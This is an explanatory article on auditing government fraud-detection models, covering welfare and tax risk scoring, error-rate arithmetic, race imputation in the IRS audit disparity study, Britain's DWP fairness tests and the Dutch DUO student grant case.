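# Auditing government fraud-detection models for unequal burdens and errors

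## How governments use models to choose whom to check

Tax authorities and benefit agencies collect and pay money based on what people tell them. Taxpayers report their income and claim credits, and benefit claimants report their earnings, their rent and who lives with them. Some of these statements are mistaken and some are lies, but no agency has the staff to check them all. Agencies increasingly choose which ones to check using software that ranks claims and tax returns by how likely each is to be wrong. This software is usually called a fraud-detection model, although much of what it finds is not fraud.

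*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on welfare surveillance, describes how agencies in several countries relied on algorithms and wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Some of those people went bankrupt or lost their jobs. The cases include Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. A model audit tests how accurate such an algorithm is, how it affects different groups, and whether the agency uses it lawfully. It differs from a tax audit, in which a tax authority checks one person's return.

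### One claim, from data to appeal

A cleaner with two part-time jobs might claim an income-related benefit. The agency's computer system takes data such as her claim form, the wages her employers report, her address and her earlier claims, and either applies rules to it or calculates a score from it. If the system uses a score, someone at the agency has to choose the threshold above which a score is too high. If the cleaner's two wage records don't match what she declared and her score is above the threshold, the system flags her claim, which means only that it selects the claim for a check, before anyone has found that she did anything wrong.

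An official is then supposed to review the case. The official may ask for payslips and bank statements, and may withhold payments while waiting for them. The review ends with a decision. If the claim was correct all along, the flag was wrongful. If the agency paid the claimant too much, she may owe a debt, plus a penalty if the official concludes that she lied. She can appeal if she understands the decision letter and answers it in time.

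Britain has a check of this kind for Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. According to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Welfare Benefits Unit, which trains benefit advisers, a review may find that a claim pays too much or too little, or involves fraud. Some people therefore receive more money after a review.

Problems can arise at any step in this process. The wage data may cover a different month from the declaration. The official may trust the score and skim the payslips, or the letter may go to an old address. An audit of the score alone would miss all of these problems.

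### Fixed rules, data matching and machine learning

The simplest systems apply rules written by people, such as "flag any application from a business founded after the cut-off date". *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress from the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines US public spending, gives a large example. The Small Business Administration used a rules-based screen, without machine learning, to check every pandemic loan it had made under one programme before September 2020. The screen identified $4.7 billion in loans that had gone to ineligible recipients or been used for unauthorised purposes.

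Data matching compares one set of records with another. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies look up a payee in lists of people who should not receive money, including the dead. In a preliminary analysis that Thomas cites, GAO matched recipients of a health insurance tax credit against death records and found more than 58,000 dead people among them, about 0.4% of recipients in 2023. In 7,000 of these cases the recorded death came before the enrolment, which is hard to explain innocently unless the death record is wrong. The others are less clear, because a person who enrolled in January and died in June was entitled to the credit for part of the year. Each match therefore needs a further check, for example of whether payments continued after the death.

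In machine learning, engineers give a program many past cases with known results instead of writing a rule, and the program finds statistical relationships between the cases' recorded features and those results. The result it learns to predict, such as overclaimed credits or total unpaid tax, is called the target. The program then scores new cases by their resemblance to the old ones. The Small Business Administration introduced a tool like this in November 2020 to rate loan forgiveness applications by fraud risk. The agency also used it to clear batches of loans that an earlier automated screen had flagged, so a score can spare people a check as well as lead to one.

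Thomas warns that wrong labels in the historical data produce wrong results, and that agencies could spend more time on a model's mistakes than the model saves. One advantage of a rule is that an outsider can read it and object to it. An auditor can rarely learn much from reading a learned model, so the main evidence is which cases it flags and what came of those flags. Agencies mix these methods, often using the output of a data match as an input to a score.

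### Fraud, honest error and official error

A benefit claim can be wrong even if nobody cheated. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits to about 24.3 million people, divides overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably be expected to understand how this affected the benefit, and acted with intent or is suspected of having done so. Claimant error is the same conduct without evidence or suspicion of intent. Official error is a mistake or delay by the authorities to which no outsider materially contributed. In the financial year ending in 2026, fraud took 2.2% of benefit spending, claimant error 0.6% and official error 0.4%, for a total of £9.9 billion. Official error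 also caused £1.2 billion in underpayments.

According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), the fraud figure includes cases where intent is only suspected, while a criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a claimant does not supply the evidence reviewers ask for and DWP ends the claim, the reviewers assume fraud and look again after four months. DWP recently started to drop that assumption for people who reclaimed Universal Credit and then produced the evidence, and this change alone cut the previous year's estimate of Universal Credit fraud by £130 million.

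US agencies report a broader category, the improper payment. By law it covers any payment that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and agencies must also count payments with missing paperwork. A court or another adjudicator decides whether somebody committed fraud. Gilman argues that before the pandemic most American welfare "fraud" consisted of honest mistakes under complicated rules, or of theft by insiders such as caseworkers. Then benefits moved online quickly, and criminal groups used stolen identities to claim them. Gilman cites an estimate that these groups and others took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment insurance, 11% to 15% of what the programme paid out in the pandemic. The British figures, which put fraud at more than three times claimant error, seem to conflict with Gilman's account of the years before 2020, but they do not refute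 it because they measure suspected fraud in a different benefit system.

Models cannot determine intent either, because payment records list amounts, dates and addresses but not why someone made a claim. At most, a model can learn which claims turned out to be wrong, or which ones officials once labelled as fraud.

### Why agencies target their checks

GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimated that fraud costs the US federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, or 3% to 7% of its average spending commitments. GAO ran a simulation using data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 on prosecutions, inspectors' reports and confirmed fraud, and added an allowance for undetected fraud. Ninety percent of the simulated losses fell within the range. The estimate was the first of its kind, and GAO still relied on it in *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government*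 (September 2026).

The width of that range reflects how little is known about the true losses. The White House budget office disputed the estimate from the start, and a senior official there called it "not plausible" in 2024, according to the Highland County Press. Under President Trump, the same office has said that the losses are certainly in the hundreds of billions. The estimate excludes fraud on the revenue side, so it doesn't cover tax evasion. GAO also warns against applying the percentages to any single agency or programme, so multiplying a food assistance budget by 7%, for example, would be a misuse. The estimate is also different from improper payments, which GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) put at $186 billion across 64 programmes in fiscal year 2025, including $153 billion in overpayments.

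GAO wants Congress to end self-attestation, the practice of paying on the applicant's own word, and blames it for much of the fraud in the pandemic. Agencies used it to get money quickly to people who needed it. Checking everyone also burdens honest applicants, which fraud figures don't measure. Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026) note in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* that eligible Americans already go without more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because they can't get through the forms, eligibility checks and renewals. If 3% of claims are fraudulent, a full check of every claim puts 97 honest people through it for every three who committed fraud. Checking at random burdens fewer people but keeps the same ratio, which targeting is supposed to improve.

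### How to count right and wrong flags

An agency can calculate how much its model improves the ratio. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims, of which 3,000 are fraudulent and, for simplicity, the rest are correct. The model flags 5,000 claims, and officials check them and find fraud in 900.

| | Fraudulent claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,100 | 5,000 |
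| Not flagged | 2,100 | 92,900 | 95,000 |
| All claims | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is 3%. The selection rate, the share of all claims that the model flags, is 5%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent, is 18% (900 out of 5,000). DWP calls this the true discovery rate. Picking 5,000 claims at random would have found about 150 frauds, so the model finds six times as many.

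The model also flags 4,100 people who did nothing wrong. Its false positive rate is therefore 4.2%, the share of the 97,000 people with correct claims who were flagged. An agency can truthfully say that its model leaves almost 96% of honest claimants alone, while a critic can truthfully say that 82% of its flags are wrong. Both statements describe the same table, and they sound so different because correct claims outnumber fraudulent ones by more than thirty to one. Raising the threshold would normally reduce the number of wrongful flags but add to the 2,100 frauds that the model already misses.

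A model's precision means little without the base rate, which depends on what the model is meant to find. DWP estimates that it overpays 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims, counting fraud, claimant error and official error. For a model meant to find any of these overpayments, a precision of 18% would be worse than choosing claims at random.

An agency can normally fill in only the top row of the table, because it checks only the claims it flags. To fill in the rest, it has to check some claims at random. DWP does this on a small scale for its national statistics. Its reviewers examined 13,043 claims for the 2026 estimates, about 0.05% of those in payment.

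Averages over all claimants can hide differences between groups. A disparate burden is a difference in how often an agency checks members of each group, or in how much hardship the checks cause them. For example, researchers found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at higher rates than others. A disparate error is a difference in how often the system is wrong about members of each group. Researchers can test for it by comparing how often a Universal Credit model's flags are correct for older and younger claimants.

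A model can select two groups at the same rate and still wrongly flag honest claims more often in one of them. Suppose two groups each file 10,000 claims, of which 600 are fraudulent, and the model flags 500 claims in each group, a selection rate of 5%. If 400 of the flags are correct in the first group but only 100 in the second, the false positive rate, the share of honest claims that are flagged, is 1.1% in the first group and 4.3% in the second. Auditors who compared only selection rates would miss this difference and pass the model.

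Suppose two groups each file 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, the model flags half of the fraudulent claims and 4% of the correct ones, so honest claimants face the same risk of being flagged and cheats have the same chance of escaping. Yet the model flags 8.6% of claims in the first group and 4.9% in the second, which is a disparate burden without a disparate error by those measures. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, does differ. It is 58% in the first group and 20% in the second, so a flag in the second group is far more likely to be wrong. Auditors therefore have to say which error they are comparing before they call a system fair or unfair.

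### How common these systems were in 2026

Tax authorities adopted AI early. OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) reports that, in a forum of more than 50 national tax administrations, over 90% had adopted AI or were adopting it in 2023, up from just over 40% in 2018. The most common use is detecting fraud and evasion. Greece compares satellite images to find undeclared buildings and also looks for new swimming pools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025). OECD's *AI in Government* describes other administrations that score taxpayers' behaviour or search their returns for anomalies.

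In the United States, Sidhu and Merluzzi count 3,611 AI uses of every kind in the federal inventory for 2025, about double the year before. The IRS had 126 in operation, including models that pick tax returns to audit. The centre that guards Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, uses roughly 250 models and about 500 staff to help review four to five million claims a day. Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reports a pilot in which an AI agent takes over routine tasks after a case has been flagged. GAO found that only 4% of federal programmes make full use of Do Not Pay, an older tool.

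Some agencies do not use models to choose whom to check. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2026) stated in July that it uses no AI models or automated systems to detect benefit fraud. It also has no estimate of how much fraud there is.

A British MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) contains a minister's written answer from October, which said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, with staff making all the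 decisions. The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation. But a review can uncover suspected fraud, so a claimant whom the model selects may still be investigated after an official's decision.

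## Measuring who is selected when race is not recorded

An auditor must know who belongs to which group to compare how often an agency checks each one, but many agencies do not have that information. The IRS does not ask for filers' race on US tax returns or obtain it from other agencies, so it has no direct way to find out whether it audits Black taxpayers more often than others.

Bloomquist (*Tax Notes*, 2019) estimated tax audit rates by county and noted that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black, while the ten least audited were mostly not. County rates can't show whom the IRS audits within a county. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, whose team included IRS and Treasury staff, used individual returns to estimate the racial gap in audit rates without knowing any filer's race (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025).

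### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers first calculated, for every return, the probability that the filer is Black. (For a married couple's joint return they used the primary filer.) They relied on three clues: the first name F, the surname S and the neighbourhood G. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(Black | F, S, G) = P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black) ÷ (the same product for Black people + the same product for non-Black people)

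Here P(F | Black) is the share of Black people who have that first name, and P(Black) is the share of the population that is Black. Suppose that share is 12%, so the odds are 12 to 88. If a filer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the formula multiplies the odds by 24. The odds become 288 to 88, a probability of about 77%.

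Multiplying the clues is valid only if they are independent among people of the same race. Among Black people, for example, a surname must not help to predict the neighbourhood. Relatives often share a surname and live near each other, so the assumption is probably false, as Elzayn and colleagues accept. If the surname in the example added no information beyond the neighbourhood, the correct multiplier would be 12 and the probability about 62%.

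The researchers took the figures for first names from mortgage applications, for surnames from the 2010 census, and for neighbourhoods from a census survey of areas with 600 to 3,000 residents. All three pieces of information were available for 73% of returns. For the rest, the researchers used whichever they had. The average probability of being Black was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the US population in 2014.

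The researchers built their estimates from each taxpayer's probability of being Black. Labeling everyone above a cut-off as Black would have been simpler, but it was inaccurate when they tested it on North Carolina taxpayers whose race they knew from voter records. A 50% cut-off identified 68% of Black taxpayers, but 35% of the people it labeled as Black were not. A 90% cut-off reduced that share to 14% but identified only 29% of Black taxpayers.

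### Two estimates of one gap

For example, suppose 1,000 returns fall into two groups. In the first, each filer has an 80% chance of being Black, and the IRS audits 2% of returns. In the second, each filer has a 10% chance of being Black, and the IRS audits 0.5% of returns.

| Chance that the filer is Black | Returns | Expected Black filers | Expected non-Black filers | Tax audits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
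| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| 10% | 800 | 80 | 720 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 760 | 8 |

The probabilistic estimator splits each return between the two groups by the probability that the filer is Black. A return with an 80% probability counts as 0.8 of a Black filer's return and 0.2 of a non-Black filer's. Black filers account for 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.6 of the tax audits, which is 1.5% of their 240 returns. The other 4.4 tax audits fall on non-Black filers' 760 returns, a rate of 0.58%. The estimated gap is about 0.92 percentage points.

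The linear estimator fits a straight line to the tax audit rate as the probability that a filer is Black rises, and the slope of that line is the estimated gap between Black and non-Black filers. The rate rises by 1.5 percentage points between probabilities of 10% and 80%, so it would rise by 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.14 points, from 0% to 100%. At those endpoints, the estimated rates are 0.29% for non-Black filers and 2.43% for Black filers.

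The two estimates differ because nobody knows which filers within each group the IRS audited. The probabilistic estimate is right if the IRS audits Black and non-Black filers at the same rate when they have the same probability score. The linear estimate is right if the audit rate does not vary with the score among filers of the same race, meaning that names and neighbourhoods are linked to audits only through race.

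Both conditions can fail at once. Suppose the IRS audits 2.2% of Black filers and 1.2% of the others in the first group, and 1.4% of Black filers and 0.4% of the others in the second. These rates produce the audits in the table. Over all 1,000 returns, the IRS audits 1.93% of Black filers and 0.44% of the others. The true gap is 1.49 percentage points, which falls between the two estimates.

### Why the truth lies between them

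Elzayn and colleagues prove when this happens. Let Y be 1 if the IRS audits a return and 0 if not, let B be 1 if the filer is Black and 0 if not, and let b be the estimated probability. In a large sample:

probabilistic estimate = true gap − average Cov(Y, B | b) ÷ Var(B)

linear estimate = true gap + average Cov(Y, b | B) ÷ Var(b)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first covariance is positive if, among filers with the same score, the IRS audits Black filers more often. The second is positive if, among filers of the same race, it audits those with higher scores more often. When both are positive, the probabilistic estimate is too low and the linear estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them. If the signs differed, the estimates would both be too low or both too high, and the true gap would lie outside the range.

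There are reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim credits for children may face more tax audits. Names and addresses only partly capture this difference in marriage rates, which would make the first covariance positive. Some research also finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes. Over part of the income range, the IRS audits poorer people more, which would make the second covariance positive.

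The ratio between the two estimates depends only on how well names and addresses separate the races, so adding more returns would not bring the estimates closer. The probabilistic estimate equals the linear one multiplied by Var(b) ÷ (mean of b × (1 − mean of b)), a fraction that is 0.43 in the example and about 0.60 in the IRS data. If every probability b were 0 or 1, the fraction would be 1 and the two estimates would agree.

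The result also requires accurate probabilities, meaning that about 30 in every 100 filers with a score of 30% are Black. It depends heavily on the assumption about the two signs. An older method, from Kallus and colleagues, doesn't make that assumption and allows any pattern of tax audits consistent with the data. When applied to the IRS, it can't establish which group the agency audits more.

### The size of the IRS disparity

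The main analysis covers 148.3 million returns for the 2014 tax year and the 780,627 tax audits that followed, excluding the small number that the IRS conducts at random for research. The IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others by the probabilistic estimate, and 1.71% and 0.36% by the linear estimate. The gap is therefore 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large relative to the overall audit rate of 0.53%. The rate for Black taxpayers is 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else.

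The IRS audited Black taxpayers more heavily across the income range, but the difference was greatest at incomes low enough to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and pays out cash if it exceeds the tax they owe. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants' returns and 0.31% of other returns, so Black taxpayers might face more audits simply because more of them claim the credit.

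Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the overall gap in audit rates to this difference among claimants, 20% to 21% to the higher share of Black taxpayers who claim the credit, and 7% to 8% to differences among people who don't claim it. Under other defensible ways of dividing the gap, the share attributed to differences among claimants ranges from 32% to 83%.

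The type of tax audit matters even more. Nearly all of the gap, 0.80 of the 0.81 percentage points in the lower estimate, comes from audits by post, in which the IRS writes to ask for documents. The IRS chose Black and non-Black taxpayers for in-person audits at almost the same rate. About 70% of the gap comes from cases in which the IRS held back the refund until the audit ended. One automated programme, the Dependent Database, accounts for 78.5% of the gap among EITC claimants. It applies rules and risk scores to claims and selects returns without an official looking at each one first.

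The gap was widest among unmarried men with dependents who claimed the credit. In that group, the audit rate for Black men was more than four percentage points higher than for other men. This could happen without any official knowing anyone's race. Much of the disparity among claimants arose because the IRS prioritized overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

### Testing the estimates against voter records

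The argument depends on the signs of two covariances, which researchers cannot determine from tax data alone. North Carolina's voter register records race, so Treasury staff matched taxpayers to it by name and address and obtained about 2.5 million matches. Using 1.6 million of these records, the researchers calculated both covariances directly. Both were positive and statistically significant (p < 0.01), for taxpayers in general and for EITC claimants.

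The researchers also used the same records for a simpler check, measuring the actual gap among people whose race is known. They reweighted the North Carolina sample to resemble the US population and compared the rates.

| Taxpayers | Probabilistic estimate, US | Linear estimate, US | Gap in reweighted North Carolina sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.81 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| EITC claimants | 1.95 | 2.89 | 2.39 |
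| Others | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

All figures are in percentage points. In the first two rows, the measured gap falls inside the range. For people who did not claim the EITC, it is above the upper estimate. The second covariance for this group was indistinguishable from zero, so the linear estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. The same doubt applies to taxpayers with higher incomes and to married couples who claim the EITC jointly.

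One state's voters may not represent the country's taxpayers, and people whose addresses match in two sets of records have probably moved less than others. The researchers repeated the test with 2023 voter records from six other states and found similar covariances, though match rates were lower. They also found comparable gaps for the 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 tax years. A working paper by Derby and colleagues (2024) independently found a disparity in a national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidised apartments.

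The exact size of the gap is less certain than the main figures suggest. The published margin of error for the lower estimate runs from 0.81 to 0.82 points, but it does not account for errors in the tables of names and neighbourhoods. When the researchers allowed for those errors, the lower estimate ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 and the upper one from 1.17 to 1.46. They also tried using only neighbourhoods, which avoids the independence assumption, and the range widened to 0.70 to 1.74, as expected with weaker predictions of race. The gap stayed well above zero in every variant.

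The study compares Black taxpayers with everyone else and counts Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black, so it can't show whether the IRS audits Hispanic, Asian or Native American taxpayers at different rates from white ones. It also measures only selection, so it would miss any disparities that arise later, when examiners assess documents or taxpayers appeal.

### Britain's 70% rule

Another way to learn about claimants' characteristics is to ask them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the fairness of a machine learning model that scores requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants. DWP asks Universal Credit claimants optional equality questions. It tests the model for a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants gave an answer other than "prefer not to say". The same threshold applies to the cases the model rates high-risk, and they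 did not meet it.

As a result, of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, DWP tested only age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It also compared couples with single claimants, people who reported an illness with those who didn't, and UK nationals with others. DWP warns that none of these groupings can stand in for a protected characteristic. A couple may be unmarried, for instance, and a reported illness may not meet the legal definition of disability.

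A selection rate based only on claimants who state their ethnicity can be wrong if the model flags the others at a different rate. Suppose 1,000 claimants belong to an ethnic minority, and 600 of them answer a question about their ethnicity. The model flags 5% of those who answer and 15% of those who don't. An auditor who relied on the answers would report a selection rate of 5% for the group, when the true rate is 9%.

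But a 70% cut-off doesn't solve this problem. If 700 people had answered and the two selection rates were unchanged, the true rate would be 8%, but the auditor would still report 5%. And just below the cut-off, DWP publishes nothing about race. It could instead show how uncertain the rate is by publishing a range, assuming first a low and then a high selection rate among those who didn't answer.

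Without such a range, readers may assume that an untested characteristic passed. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", although it had no usable figures on race, sex or disability. In the comparisons it could make, DWP found inconsistencies by age and nationality, and it decided to retrain the model.

DWP also reported that it could find no direct proxies for the other protected characteristics. Names and neighbourhoods would be indirect proxies, but using them would require a British equivalent of the North Carolina records. Nobody could check the signs on which the American method depends without knowing the race of at least some claimants.

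### Linking records in the Netherlands

Dutch auditors obtained better data because another part of the government already had it. The Education Executive Agency (DUO) pays student grants, and students who lived away from their parents could receive a larger one. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple scoring rule to look for students who had falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The rule gave higher scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or registered close to their parents' address. Officials then reviewed the lists and chose students to check, usually by visiting their homes.

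In 2023 journalists reported that students with a migration background seemed heavily overrepresented among those accused. The first official inquiries had no data on individual students' origins. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* reported that the education ministry had admitted visits were more common in neighbourhoods with many migrants and among students with non-Dutch-sounding surnames. The American study used much the same clues. The consultancy PwC, using migration figures by postcode, could not say with full certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way.

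The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and DUO asked the national statistics office to link its selections to students' origins. The office already had data on where students and their parents were born. It returned group totals instead of individual records, rounded them to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The figures covered 1,401 groups and more than 300,000 students.

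Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an analysis by a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, followed these students from the score to the appeal. (The title means "preventing bias".) In 2014, students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, made up 22.0% of the 248,650 grant recipients. They were 36.0% of the students whom the rule rated high risk and 63.2% of those whom officials chose for a check. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

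- 2.0 times as likely to receive a high-risk rating
- 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a check
- 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse

The rule did not use origin, but two of its three inputs, education level and distance from parents, acted as proxies for it. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those at the lowest vocational levels and 13.2% of those at university. They also tended to live closer to their parents. They were older on average, which lowered their scores because the rule scored younger students higher, but this did not cancel out the effect of the other two inputs.

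Officials added a larger disparity when they chose among the students the rule had rated high risk. They were 5.5 times as likely to choose a student with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials. The working instructions may explain part of the disparity, since they ruled out visits to student residences and directed attention to students registered with relatives. In 2019 the rule rated students with a non-European background high risk slightly less often than those of Dutch origin, partly because many had parents with no known address and so received no rating. Officials still chose them 3.6 times as often, so an auditor who tested only the 2019 scores might have passed the system.

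Algorithm Audit's percentages from the linked data for 2014 imply that officials recorded misuse after about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of visits to everyone else. Judged by precision, the flags were more often wrong for the other students. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings against students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. More checks do explain more findings, but they don't explain why officials found misuse in a higher share of those checks.

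These shares also do not prove that students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. Officials chose whom to visit, and nobody could test whether inspectors judged the same evidence in the same way. DUO had also checked some students at random, but too few to settle the question. When students objected to a decision, officials upheld the objections equally often whatever the student's origin. The evidence is clearer about the burden on students who had done nothing wrong than about the underlying rate of misuse.

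The bias looked worse in the new data than in the surname studies. Even among students with a low risk score, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The government set aside €61 million for compensation.

### The privacy objection

Many people do not want the state to record their race or ethnicity. An agency that holds such data could leak it, pass it to the police or put it into the model that an auditor wants to test. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health for reasons like these. The EU's AI Act allows an exception where such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but lawyers are unsure how the two laws interact.

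Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried to audit the rule without demographic data. They used software to sort the 2014 students into clusters by education, age and how far they lived from their parents, looking for clusters with unusually high risk ratings. In one cluster, the rule had rated 50% of students high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. They then used the statistics office's totals to estimate that 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

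This can help an auditor decide where to look. But the clusters come from the same three inputs as the score, so any rule that treats vocational students as riskier will produce a cluster of vocational students with high ratings, and someone still has to know who those students are. The clusters also could not have revealed that officials treated students with the same rating differently by origin. Holstege and colleagues regard the tool as a starting point for human experts, who have to decide whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

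The main reply to the privacy objection is that agencies' not knowing people's race or origin did not protect anyone in these cases. The IRS and DUO both checked some groups far more than others for years, even though neither used race or origin as an input. Imputation also raises privacy concerns, since it attaches a guess about race to each person's tax return, including the returns of people who would have refused to state their race. A linked record is more accurate, and may be less intrusive if the agency that chooses whom to check never sees it.

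Both research teams worked roughly this way. The Dutch statistics office kept the individual records and released only totals. In the United States, Treasury staff matched the voter records in a separate, closed environment, left out all information on voting and party, and gave the other researchers anonymous results. These safeguards reduce the risk of misuse, but they rely on the government to keep the two sets of staff apart.

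When a statistics office withholds figures for groups of fewer than ten people, it protects individuals, but it can also prevent auditors from seeing what happens to a small minority. In the Dutch data for 2019, only 740 students received a home visit. If those students were divided by country of origin, type of education and outcome, many of the groups would be too small to publish.

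## How the choice of target changes who is audited

The racial gap in tax audits could arise without the IRS knowing anyone's race. Before the agency predicts which returns contain errors, it has to decide which errors to look for, such as credits claimed for the wrong child or income that a business did not report. If one group makes more errors of the kind the IRS looks for, even a model that predicts those errors perfectly will select more of that group.

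The choice of target matters most for people who claim the EITC. Their high audit rate dates to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans preserved the credit's funding and the Clinton administration stepped up enforcement. According to Elzayn and colleagues, claimants' returns have recently made up about 40% or more of IRS audits of individuals.

### The Dependent Database

The IRS's Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014 and accounted for 78.5% of the racial gap in audit rates among claimants. Because those shares are close, the gap per tax audit must have been about as large in the other programmes that selected claimants, so flaws peculiar to this database can't fully explain the gap.

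According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the database first applies a set of rules to find signs of error, such as two returns that list the same child. Some rules compare the return with outside records. The Federal Case Registry holds child support orders and custody details, and Kidlink, a file from the Social Security Administration, links children to their birth parents. If these records contradict the return, the system flags it.

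A scoring model then ranks the flagged returns. From 2009, the IRS used a model with 44 rules, drawn from patterns in past tax audits, to predict whether a tax audit would change a return. Each rule had a confidence value, and a return's score depended on how many rules it triggered and on their confidence values. The IRS audited the highest-scoring returns first and worked down until it had filled its planned workload.

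GAO found that a return could score lower than another even though it triggered all the same rules and more. Averaging the rules' confidence levels, for example, would have this effect. A return that triggers one rule with 90% confidence would score 90%, while a return that triggers that rule and a second one with 60% confidence would score 75%, even though it shows one more sign of error.

The outside records also have gaps. Kidlink covers only parents, so it can't confirm the claim of a grandmother or aunt who is entitled to the credit. Custody details may be out of date because families have to report changes themselves. In 2011 the IRS judged the registry too unreliable to justify freezing refunds outside the normal audit process, but kept using it to choose whom to audit.

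Elzayn and colleagues found that the father's details were missing from birth records substantially more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers, while the mother's were missing at roughly equal rates across races. Without the father's details, it is harder to confirm the claim of a father who lives with his child and is entitled to the credit. This may help explain why the gap was widest among unmarried men with dependents.

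### Simulating other ways to choose

The database might simply be finding the people who owe the most. The IRS's ordinary records can't show whether this is true, because the agency learns whether a return was accurate only if it chose to check it, a problem known as selective labels. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line for research. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and studied the returns that claimed the EITC.

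They first compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, using this formula for each race:

audit rate at a given amount = overall audit rate × share of audited claimants with that amount ÷ share of all claimants with that amount

Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group's returns, and a certain level of underreporting appears on 20% of the group's audited returns but only 10% of all its returns, a share that comes from the random sample. The audit rate at that level is then 3% × 20 ÷ 10, or 6%. Black claimants tended to underreport more than others, but the IRS audited them at a higher rate at every level of underreporting. Differences in underreporting therefore do not explain the gap in audit rates.

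The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing which returns to audit. They treated the random sample as the whole population of EITC claimants, ranked the returns, and selected from the top until they reached 1.45%, the actual audit rate for claimants. Two of the rankings used the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns.

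| How returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per tax audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

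The audit rates by race come from the probabilistic estimator. Changing the model's target from overclaimed credits to total underreported tax reverses the racial gap in those rates. Audits selected by the total-tax model also find 71% more per return than audits selected by the credit model. The change does not burden more people who made no mistake, since about 90% of the returns the total-tax model selects contain some underreporting, compared with 89% for the credit model.

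With total tax as the target, however, the predictive model would audit non-Black claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. People who think those who owe the most should be audited most may accept this, but anyone who wants equal rates would object to both targets.

Prediction errors widen the gap too. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the IRS would audit Black claimants at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than other claimants. The credit model's predictions raise the difference to 1.75 points, close to the actual gap of 1.96. Better predictions could therefore narrow the gap but not close it while the target stayed the same.

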